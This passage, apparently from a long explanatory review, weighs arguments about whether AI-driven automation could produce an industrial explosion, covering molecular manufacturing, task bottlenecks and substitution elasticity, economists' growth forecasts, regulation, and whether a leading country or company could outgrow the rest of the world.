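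#### Whether machines could beat biology

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineering could easily surpass biology. Evolution can only make small changes that help at every step, and it must work with proteins, whose shape depends on weak forces. An engineer can start from scratch with stronger materials. For example, aircraft carry 10,000 times as much as the strongest birds and fly more than ten times as fast.

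This comparison is convincing for strength but less so for copying speed. Evolution never selected birds for carrying freight, but it has selected microbes for rapid reproduction for over three billion years. It would be less surprising if microbes were already near the limit on copying speed, at least for machines that have to find their own materials. Freitas similarly expects early nanomachines to be little more energy-efficient than natural enzymes.

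Biology therefore supports a limited version of Davidson and Hadshar's inference. Tiny systems can copy themselves completely, in as little as hours when there is plenty of room. But nothing in biology shows that a system able to make steel, chips and power lines could double in days.

### Whether an AI could design them mostly by thinking

If molecular machines took decades of laboratory work to develop, ordinary factories could transform the economy long before the machines were ready. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at all mental work) could develop them much sooner, because designing them is mostly a problem of thought. They concede that there would be some physical tests, but think the experiments and testing need not take very long. They also say their broader argument about the danger of AI doesn't depend on nanotechnology.

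In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the evidence for what Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria", cell-sized machines made of diamond-like material. titotal found a small literature, most of it theoretical. Freitas and Ralph Merkle had calculated in 2008 that nine kinds of molecular tool could build diamond structures and more tools, but no one had built diamond that way. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham won a five-year grant to test such ideas and succeeded mainly in moving silicon atoms. titotal concluded that the technology was far from working and that an AI could not skip the experiments needed to develop it.

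One reason is that exact quantum calculations become impossibly large for all but small groups of atoms, so chemists use approximations, and their errors can be large enough to matter. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the energy barrier to a reaction changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 50, and an error of 0.3 electronvolts changes it by a factor of over 100,000. A designer who can't tell which reactions the approximation gets wrong has to test them.

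Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares replied to this kind of argument in their supplement, without mentioning titotal. They argued that engineers need only one design that works, so the failure of even a thousand designs doesn't show that the goal is out of reach. Designers could also choose reactions with wide safety margins, as Drexler tried to do, and avoid those that are hard to predict. And they could start from proteins, which already work.

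This is a good reply to the claim that molecular machines are impossible. It is weaker as an argument about how long they would take to develop, because finding the one design that works may take many failures. Diamond's poor record is also weaker evidence than it might be, because few people have worked on it and they had little money.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is perhaps the best available evidence, and it supports both sides. It can predict in minutes a shape that used to take a laboratory months or years to determine, and it does so without fully simulating the physics. But it learned from around 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century. No comparable collection exists for reactions at the tip of a diamond tool, so an AI would have to gather much of the data first.

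How long that takes depends mostly on how many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If each round takes a day, 1,000 rounds take almost three years, however fast the AI thinks. An AI that learned enough from each round to need only 50 would finish in seven weeks. It could run thousands of tests in parallel within each round, but it would need thousands of instruments, which somebody would have to build or buy. Thinking faster doesn't by itself reduce the number of rounds, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there would be.

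## Human tasks, regulation and other brakes

Most economists who study AI expect nothing like a yearly doubling of output. Some doubt that machines will soon be able to do all the work. Others accept that machines may do nearly all of it, but argue that the few remaining human tasks would limit how fast output grows. The second argument is harder to answer, because it applies however good AI becomes at the other tasks.

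### When a few tasks still need people

Suppose a factory has thousands of robots, but a person has to inspect every product. The factory can sell only as many products as its inspectors can check, however many robots it buys.

Most cases are less strict, because more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is zero, production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. When it is 1 or above, enough machines can make up for any shortage of people. Between zero and 1, the inputs are complements, so each extra machine adds less and output approaches a ceiling.

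The standard formula for two inputs shows where the ceiling is. Let machine work *M* and human work *H* both equal 1 today, and let human work be 5 per cent of the mix. Output is then

*Y* = (0.95 × *M*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + 0.05 × *H*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

When *σ* is below 1, the machine term shrinks towards zero as *M* grows. If human work doesn't increase, output can never exceed

(1/0.05)^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) = 20^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

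times its present level. With a *σ* of 0.5, unlimited machines raise output at most 20-fold. With a *σ* of 0.25, they raise it only 2.7-fold, which is less than one and a half doublings.

Binder replies that human work on the remaining tasks would increase, because the people freed from all the other tasks could move into them. If one task in 20 still needs people, 20 times as many people can do it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give a formula for this case. Moving all the workers multiplies each ceiling by 20:

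| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if human work does not increase | Ceiling if all freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Binder's 20-fold figure is therefore the lowest in the last column. Binder assumes that machines can't make up for missing people at all, but also that everyone can do the remaining work.

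The second assumption is doubtful. The American labour force is about 165 million people. Suppose that 8 million of them now do the tasks that machines can't, and that only a quarter of the labour force could learn to do them. Human work on these tasks could then grow about fivefold, and with fixed proportions, so could output.

How many freed workers can move into a task depends on the task. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) lists some tasks that people may keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Many people could learn wiring, especially with an AI system instructing them. Far fewer could learn to build the mirrors of a lithography machine, and training doesn't help if the law reserves a decision for one official. The workers must also live in the right place and want the job,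 and they may not want it if the new economy gives them an income without it.

It also matters which products need the human tasks, since a shortage of kindergarten teachers doesn't slow steel production. Human services may become very expensive compared with manufactured goods, which economists call cost disease. This could keep GDP growth low even while the output of steel, chips and electricity doubled every year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively even if measured GDP did not. The human tasks that matter for the balance of power between humans and AI are those in mines, factories, power plants and building sites.

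Binder adds that engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by the time production had grown 20-fold. At one doubling a year, they would have a little over four years. That may be enough, but he offers no evidence about the particular tasks that would be left. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works out when people would keep such jobs permanently. If computing power is limited, a high cost of automating a task can be enough. If computing power grows without limit, there must be at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate. This is a demanding condition, although a law that reserved a task for people would have the same effect.

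### How strict the bottlenecks are

The value of *σ* matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it for an economy in which machines do almost everything. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti cite a newer estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but use 0.3 for substitution between tasks. A lower figure for tasks makes sense, because part of what economists measure as substitution between capital and labour is firms moving tasks from workers to machines, and firms can't do that with tasks machines can't perform.

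Jones and Tonetti use this value to calculate that output would rise by only 18 per cent if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. However, this calculation leaves the freed workers idle. If manual work also accounts for a third of GDP and all the cognitive workers moved into it, the same formula gives a rise of about 48 per cent. Doubling the machines as well would raise output by about 136 per cent. Even this looks small beside infinite productivity, but output could rise further if robots can also do the manual work.

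Their full model lets automation spread. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. The result depends on how fast machines improve:

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Machines improve as they have in American business generally | Growth reaches 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 |
| All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry | Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040 |
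| The same, with every task eventually automated | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |

No real economy can have infinite income, so the last row means only that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. In the first case, growth is almost the same for decades whether machines will eventually do every task or only 97 per cent of them. We therefore couldn't infer from growth over the next few decades whether an explosion would come later.

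Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and they rely on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms automated over the past century. They also calibrate their model to an economy in which people operate the machines. The model is a careful account of gradual automation, but it doesn't contradict Binder's calculation, which starts from the end point of the model's full-automation case.

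Other recent models reach similar conclusions. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labour may be complements at any given moment, but machines can do more and more tasks as data and capital accumulate, so growth can run away despite the bottlenecks. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), bottlenecks also fail to prevent runaway growth if automation advances fast enough. In all these models, the result depends on whether machines keep taking over the tasks that limit output.

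### The case that AI will add little

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, gives the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he multiplies the share of economic activity that AI affects by the average cost saving, and estimates a productivity gain of no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. By June 2026 his estimate was about 0.55 per cent, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

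The low result comes mainly from the assumption that firms will find it profitable to automate only about 5 per cent of tasks. If AI made 5 per cent of economic activity 11 per cent cheaper, for example, productivity would rise by 0.55 per cent, while the same saving on half of all activity would raise it by 5.5 per cent. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a *year*, roughly ten times as much.

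Acemoglu has good reasons for a low figure. Studies of AI mostly test easy tasks with clear right answers, while much of the economy consists of harder tasks that depend on context. Firms also have to pay to fit AI into their work, which can use up the savings. Binder objects that Acemoglu's ten-year forecast essentially assumes AI will stay as it was in 2023, and this criticism seems fair. MIT News reports that Acemoglu told the *Washington Post* that AI had accelerated around the start of 2026, yet his estimate is about as low as before.

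However, he and Binder disagree less than it appears from their numbers. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large gains would need "something close to AGI", meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He doubts that AGI is near and expects no widespread automation in the next few years, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*. He and Binder therefore disagree mainly about whether full automation will arrive. Acemoglu's method is designed for modest changes to today's economy and can't show what would happen if factories could make their own workers.

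### The case for explosive growth, and nine objections

Tom Davidson wrote an early detailed report on that question in 2021 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, enough to double it in about 2.6 years.

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, which suggests that growth will continue at a similar rate. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth has sped up greatly, which suggests that it may do so again. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent.

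Davidson explains both patterns with a feedback loop. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Around 1880, people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop. If AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, more output would again mean more workers, and growth could speed up again. Davidson found explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Stagnation also seemed highly plausible to Davidson, because population growth is slowing and new ideas are becoming harder to find.

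The history alone is weak evidence for very fast growth, because the old data are uncertain and a curve that fits them predicts infinite output by 2047. The mechanism is more convincing, because ordinary growth models also predict very fast growth once output can buy more workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, reviewed nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth. The middle column below shows whether each objection is to full automation itself or to what would follow it.

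| Objection | What it disputes | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Whether full automation arrives | Unlikely to prevent it |
| Some tasks will take decades to automate | Whether it arrives | Unlikely |
| AI will be too unreliable to use without supervision | Whether it arrives | Unlikely |
| People will prefer human-made goods and services | Whether it arrives | Very unlikely |
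| Land, energy or capital will run short | What follows | Unlikely |
| Research will become too difficult | What follows | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws will limit growth | What follows | Very unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | How to measure it | Unlikely |
| Past technologies did not speed up growth | Both | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu think each objection will probably fail, but they consider explosive growth only about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. These two views are consistent. If five objections each had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, four each had a 3 per cent chance, and all nine were independent, the chance that they would all fail would be only 52 per cent. They point out that the objections are related, since several depend on a low *σ*, so multiplying the probabilities exaggerates the objections' combined strength.

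Their answer on unreliable AI depends heavily on *σ*. If people had to supervise a quarter of all tasks and *σ* were 1/3, output could rise only eightfold, even if all workers moved to those tasks. Three doublings would still be dramatic within a decade, but they would fall well short of an open-ended explosion.

### What economists expect

The most detailed recent survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, only slightly above the usual official forecasts of 1.7 to 2.0 per cent.

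On average, these economists gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). Even when asked to assume very rapid progress, they predicted annual growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050, according to the survey team's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). At that rate, output doubles every 20 years.

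This partly contradicts Binder's view that economists predict slow growth because they deny that full automation will come. Economists also expect slow growth in a scenario with extremely capable AI. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes AI in that scenario as surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, not necessarily all, so plenty of bottlenecks may remain. To settle the point, a survey would have to ask about a world in which machines can do every task in production at a lower cost than people. Respondents who still predicted 3.5 per cent growth would have to explain what held it back.

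### Slow adoption

A technology can work for decades before most firms use it. Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. He also expects AI workers to spread faster than cars or trains did, because a firm could hire them much as it hires skilled employees.

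The delay matters less if new firms can build automated plants without waiting for old ones to change. In Binder's model of a small automated sector, cutting investment to a tenth delayed the changeover by only about four years. But a few years would matter a great deal to a country whose rival adopted the technology first.

Steady adoption could also produce slow growth for most of a century and then very fast growth. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of all tasks each year, *σ* is 0.5, machines are plentiful, and freed workers move at once to the remaining tasks. Automating the first half of all tasks takes 50 years and quadruples output, so growth averages 2.8 per cent a year. Going from 90 to 95 per cent also quadruples output but takes only five years, so growth averages 32 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue from this pattern that slow automation might delay explosive growth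 without preventing it.

The delay could still be long enough to keep growth below their threshold. If output rose 10,000-fold at a steady rate over 80 years, it would grow about 12 per cent a year. They consider such a long delay implausible, because estimates of the computing needed for full automation don't put it far enough beyond the first useful AI. That reasoning applies better to software than to physical work, where data and machinery may take longer to accumulate.

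### Demand and finance

If machines take people's jobs, investors would still buy the products at first. Binder expects them to compete for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods and might even draw more people into factories. Later, consumers would need enough income from shares, government payments or the remaining jobs to buy the output. Without it, production of consumer goods would stall even though many people were still poor.

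Even if consumer demand were weak, factory owners and governments could keep buying machines from one another. Weak demand is therefore a better reason to doubt that prosperity would be widespread than to doubt that productive capacity would grow.

Somebody also has to save enough to pay for the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

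where *c* is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and *s* is the share of output that society saves. If *c* is $15,000, their estimate from the hardware prices of 2023, society must save about 20 per cent. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved far more. If AI costs ten times as much, people would have to save everything. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, however, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years.

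The formula leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that machines wear out slowly. If they lose 30 per cent of their value a year, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the necessary saving rate is about 40 per cent. A democracy would struggle to save that much if its citizens wanted to spend their new wealth.

Investors might also wait for prices to fall. If a $130,000 robot does $54,750 worth of work a year and its price will halve within a year, a buyer who waits saves $65,000 and loses $54,750, so waiting is better. A $30,000 robot that does $262,800 worth of work a year is worth buying at once. Rapid improvement could therefore slow the early build-up, when robots are barely profitable, but not the later stages.

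### Experiments that cannot be hurried

Some research takes a fixed amount of time. To find out whether a bearing lasts five years, engineers may have to run it for five years or rely on a faster test that might mislead them. An economy that doubles every year becomes 32 times as large in that time, so it would have to build most of its machines before the results came in.

This limits acceleration more than growth itself. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy in which doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent. With that estimate, growth speeds up if doubling all the machines and workers would raise output by at least 60 per cent without new ideas, because the two gains together double output. If experiments can't run faster, extra researchers will raise productivity by less, and growth might never speed up.

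An economy can copy existing factory designs without new science. Binder's yearly doubling assumes no research, so slow experiments don't refute it. Slow experiments would matter most at the start, when engineers had to find out whether the first automated mines and building sites worked reliably.

### Permits and deliberate limits

A government could slow an industrial explosion without meaning to. New plants usually need planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid. If permission takes two years, a firm can apply early for the plants it expects to need, so the wait delays the first plants but does not have to slow later growth. A wait for a grid connection can do more harm because it may leave a finished plant idle.

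Suppose capital could double every ten months without delays. If every new plant stood idle for two years before it could start, the doubling time would rise to about 22 months. With a five-year wait, it would be almost three years. Even long waits would therefore leave growth far above today's rate, provided they didn't get longer.

A fixed number of permits per year would be a much tighter limit. If officials can approve 100 plants a year, an industry that starts with 100 plants can double in the first year, but to keep doubling annually it would need 1,600 approvals in the fifth. Its growth would stop being exponential unless plants became larger, the government hired more officials, or AI systems took over the officials' work. Governments already have the power to approve plants, so keeping that power in human hands could be one of the most effective brakes.

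Governments can also set limits on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments could restrict the training of very large AI models, forbid AI to work unsupervised in places such as courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to withhold training data. Public anger might push them to do so. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that societies where 30 or 40 per cent of new graduates couldn't find work have had revolutions. Job losses on that scale might come well before robots could run factories, while workers still had considerable political power.

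### Whether someone would always say yes

Binder thinks regulation will slow the deployment of robots, but that stopping it entirely would be very hard. If one American state bans them, the factories will move to another. If the whole country bans them, China may build the robots, and if both countries ban them, they must still stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. He writes that some country would accept the robots, because doing so would make it far richer within a few years and that temptation would persist.

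Britain's failed attempt to guard the technology of the Industrial Revolution supports him. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how the government banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and workers left illegally. Parliament finally repealed the bans as futile. But Britain was using the technology freely at home and trying to keep it from other countries, which is different from every major power agreeing to limit its own use.

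Cases of that kind are mixed:

- **Nuclear power.** Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while neighbouring France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. A country can refuse a valuable technology for decades, but its refusal doesn't bind others.
- **Ozone-destroying chemicals.** Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out profitable chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Manufacturers had affordable substitutes, however, so the agreement cost each country little.
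- **Nuclear weapons.** Treaties, pressure and security guarantees have helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, although they have not stopped the spread completely. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the best comparison for AI, because the military and economic rewards are so large.

None of these technologies could have multiplied a country's output tenfold, so they probably make restraint look easier than it would be for exponential manufacturing. But the nuclear case shows that restraint can last for decades even when a technology offers great power. A delay of that length would give people time to prepare, whether or not it ultimately prevented explosive growth.

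Binder's claim that an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere" also depends on closure. A small country that welcomed the robots would still need chips, lithography machines and other equipment from abroad for many doublings. If the few states that make these things agreed to withhold them, the small country's permission would do little to make the build-up possible. Restraint would be much harder if one of those states wanted the build-up for itself.

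Factories are easier to monitor than software. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given AI capability every 9 to 16 months, which makes limits on training steadily harder to enforce. But power plants and steelworks are large and hot, so they are hard to hide from satellites.

Moorhouse's interview with Binder also covers why competition would make an agreement to limit growth unstable. The degree of instability depends on how soon others would notice a country cheating. Suppose all countries agree to grow by no more than 10 per cent a year, and one with 1 per cent of the others' output secretly grows at 60 per cent. It would catch up in a little over 12 years. A country starting with 10 per cent of their output would take about six years. The others would have time to respond, but they would have to be willing to.

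### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could fall behind in developing advanced AI but still be the first to build an industry with it. An authoritarian government can clear land, overrule local objections and hold down consumption more easily than a democratic one. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that China is ahead of the United States in integrating AI into manufacturing and robotics, though behind in large language models.

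Overruling objections would probably speed growth more than forcing people to save. In Binder's model of the changeover, cutting consumption to the minimum brought the first doubling forward by only about two months. Saving would matter more later. With round-the-clock staffing, the economy grows at a rate of 0.59 a year if all output is reinvested, compared with 0.32 if people consume part of it. After five years, full reinvestment would make the economy almost four times as large as it would otherwise be.

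Critics can cite Acemoglu, who has long argued that countries prosper when their institutions let many people take part and reward innovation, and that rulers who concentrate power tend to extract wealth instead. This objection is serious if growth depends on new ideas, but weaker if growth consists mainly of copying factories that already work, which the Soviet Union managed for several decades.

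A reader of Davidson and MacAskill's podcast page raised a different problem. Market prices help to work out where resources should go, and AI might do this well for a central planner. But prices also reveal what people want and would accept in return, which a planner may be unable to discover any other way. The objection is strongest for consumer goods. A planner who wants mainly steel and machine tools needs to know less about consumers' preferences, but would still need honest reports from the firms and AI systems that make these goods. The reader accepts that the problem would largely disappear if a single AI system, or many whose goals fully agreed, ran the whole economy.

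Democracies can also change their rules. Many of them directed industry and rationed consumption during the Second World War, and they could do so again if they saw a rival pulling ahead. Authoritarian states would then keep their advantage only until democracies noticed it and agreed to respond. But if a rival's industry doubled every year, it would quadruple during a two-year argument about permits.

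## When a head start becomes a lasting lead

If a country fell behind by a factor of four while it debated permits, it would stay behind by a factor of four once its industry doubled every year like the leader's, because two quantities that grow at the same rate keep the same ratio. The ratio would increase only if the leader grew faster, either by reinvesting more or by having better technology.

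Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double in about a year if it reinvested everything and in 20 months if it reinvested half. The table compares two economies that would otherwise be equal, counting from the time when both are growing:

| Source of the lead | Ratio after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year head start, then both double every 12 months | 4 | 4 | 4 |
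| Leader doubles every 12 months, follower every 20 | 1.7 | 4 | 16 |
| Leader doubles every 6 months, follower every 12 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

Five years of higher saving are therefore worth as much as a two-year head start. But a follower can respond by saving more itself, while it can't get lost years back.

The fourfold figure also assumes that both countries have already completed the transition to an automated economy. In Binder's central case for the United States, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. When the leader reaches four times today's energy output, a follower two years behind has a little over twice today's, so the leader produces less than twice as much energy as the follower. Its lead in robots and machine tools would probably be larger, because their output rises much sooner.

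### Whether a small actor could overtake everyone

If a company or small state with 0.1 per cent of world output doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent a year, its output would match the rest of the world's after 10.4 years. With monthly doubling, this would take ten months.

The rest of the world is unlikely to carry on as before for ten years. If a rival with 25 per cent of world output adopts the same methods, it starts with 250 times as much as the small actor did. The small actor stays ahead only if it has grown 250-fold by then, which takes about eight doublings.

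| Doubling time of the small actor | Time to equal the rest of the world | Head start needed over a rival with 25% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 34 years | 27 years |
| 1 year | 10.4 years | 8.3 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | 8 months |
| 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 16 weeks |

These head starts only bring the small actor level with its rival, and a fourfold lead would take two more doublings.

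The small-actor claim is therefore implausible at the speeds Binder calculates for today's equipment, about nine months per doubling at best. Even at four months, the fast end of his range for redesigned production, the actor would need rivals to stand aside for almost three years. The claim becomes plausible if industry can double in a month or less, but only untested designs might reach that speed. The actor would also need suppliers to keep selling to it throughout.

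Leads in AI may be much shorter than eight years. Davidson and Hadshar, in their note for Forethought, expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to make millions of robots, even with a perfect design. So a six-month lead in AI could end before the leader's factories had doubled once.

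Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) ends with the case of a single company. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times its yearly output. A company could not feasibly buy more than half of that, even spending $1 trillion a year. But if it somehow acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before others matched its AI, doubling that capital every month would leave it with $512 trillion.

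Davidson thinks this outcome is unlikely but "strikingly plausible". He originally thought such fast doubling was unlikely soon after AI could do human work, when he estimates doubling would take about a year. He later added that the company might have much better AI by the time it needed monthly doubling, and raised his estimate of its chances. The company would also have to keep a monopoly on the best AI and persuade its government not to intervene, even though the government would have strong national security reasons to intervene.

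### Growth that speeds up with size

Davidson's main argument concerns countries, and it relies on growth that accelerates as an economy gets larger. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, so that

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *k* is a constant. Suppose that the follower starts with an output of 1 and grows at 2 per cent a year, while the leader starts with 1.5 and grows at 3 per cent. After 30 years the leader has an output of 15 and the follower 2.5, a ratio of 6. Three years later, the ratio is 51. The formula makes the leader's output infinite a few months after that, so it must fail before then, but it shows how a modest lead could become enormous.

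A leader can pull far ahead even if growth stays finite. In a footnote to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson again considers a leader with 50 per cent more output than its follower. At 3 per cent growth, the leader is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead if both follow the same accelerating path. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

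The podcast with Davidson and MacAskill makes a related claim, that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. Rich countries have recently taken roughly that long to double their output, partly by inventing better technology. But a country that doubled its output by copying existing factories would have twice as many goods of the same quality, and its technology might be no better than its rival's.

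#### Why half of world output matters

Trade weakens the argument when it is applied to a single country. Countries that trade freely can use one another's machines and ideas, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while all other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would accelerate faster than its own. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

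Davidson thinks the United States or China could pass that mark. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold while the rest of the world's did not change, the American share would rise from 25 to 73 per cent. Under the same assumptions, China's share would rise from about 20 per cent to two-thirds.

The comparison is loose, because Britain's *share* of world output rose eightfold, and a country that already produces a quarter of the total cannot match that. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world gains nothing from the leader's technology. But an eightfold rise is only three doublings, and the United States would only have to triple its output to match the current output of the rest of the world. If automated industry can double every year, the first large country to build it could reach half of world output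 before its rivals decided whether to follow.

A country with more than half of world output increases its share only if growth speeds up with size. If all countries grew at the same constant rate, a country with 60 per cent of world output would stay at 60 per cent. Binder's calculation of yearly doubling, which assumes no new technology, therefore doesn't by itself support Davidson's argument. That argument also depends on better robots or cheaper factories continuing to raise the growth rate.

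#### The cost of cutting off trade

Davidson accepts that ending trade would be costly, since the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography machines. But even if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, he argues, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and would soon recover. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, in which the leader's output keeps rising while the rest of the world slows down.

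How soon the leader recovers depends on the doubling time. Making up for a threefold loss takes 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if the economy doubles yearly and 11 days if it doubles weekly. Davidson's "few weeks of slower growth" applies only to an economy that already doubles every week or so.

The loss might also be unequal. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its output and everyone else lost half of theirs, the two sides would end up with equal output and the leader would no longer have a majority. The country that lacks the lithography machines could well lose more.

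### How rivals catch up

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing of the objections he considers. Followers can copy what a leader has to invent. He notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced its model o1, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing power, which made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Anyone who buys access to a model can train another model on its answers, and anyone who buys a chip or robot can take it apart to see how it works.

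Past industrial leaders have had little success in stopping other countries from catching up. Britain's bans on exporting machinery and skilled workers failed, and the American economy is now about eight times the size of Britain's. In the figures Forethought charts, income per person had reached about nine-tenths of the American level in Japan and South Korea by 2022, and more than a third in China.

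However, these countries took decades to catch up. When output doubled every 23 years, a ten-year delay in copying gave the leader only a 35 per cent lead. With yearly doubling, the same delay would give the leader about 1,000 times the follower's output. If a follower can't start doubling until it has copied the leader's robots, the leader's head start is as long as the copying takes. The historical record is evidence that technology spreads, but not that it would spread fast enough to prevent a lasting lead.

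AI speeds up invention, and it should speed up copying too. A rival with equally good AI could examine a captured robot and redesign its own factories almost as quickly as the leader builds new ones, while a rival that relied on human engineers might take a year to understand a product that the leader would already have replaced. Whether the lead lasts therefore depends a great deal on how long the leader can keep the best AI to itself.

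#### Why the leader's own companies would help its rivals

The leading country's companies would have good reason to sell their technology abroad. Most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn far more by working with foreign firms than by refusing to. Davidson imagines an American AI system telling German workers how to make robots with the machines they already have. Those robots and the next generation of robots would then be in Germany.

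If factories everywhere copied themselves at the same rate, the American share of physical output would stay at about a quarter. American companies might own many of the factories abroad and take the profits, but foreign governments could tax the profits or seize the factories. Suppliers with no close competitor, such as ASML, could also demand a large share of the gains. If the leading AI company was only six months ahead, such a supplier might wait and deal with the next one.

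A sale that benefits both firms can still weaken the leading country's position. The American seller gets the revenue, but every rival country gains a chance to learn how the product works, and the seller has no reason to take that into account. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many profitable sales. This would make the country poorer at first, and American companies would lose business to Chinese competitors.

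Governments sometimes block such sales. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, and Binder reports that it temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, days after its release in 2026. Davidson thinks the most likely attempt to keep a lead this way would come from the United States and its allies, which together already produce more than half of world output and might extend these controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized control of the American government and wanted power more than wealth might also try.

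If 51 of 100 equal partners form an alliance to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Partners who foresee this might prefer to let nobody fall behind. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop partners who shared an ideology. A single country wouldn't have the problem, because its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away. But in an alliance, members that controlled essential supplies, such as the Netherlands, could also leave before they became irrelevant.

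He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort or whether the effort would succeed. Rivals seem likely to copy the technology by default, since they need only one good source and the leader has to block nearly every sale and leak to stop them.

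### Simulated races

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a mathematical model to study when a lead fades and when it grows. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The model assumes that AI can replace all human labour. In some versions, a fourth gap, in ordinary capital, also changes slowly.

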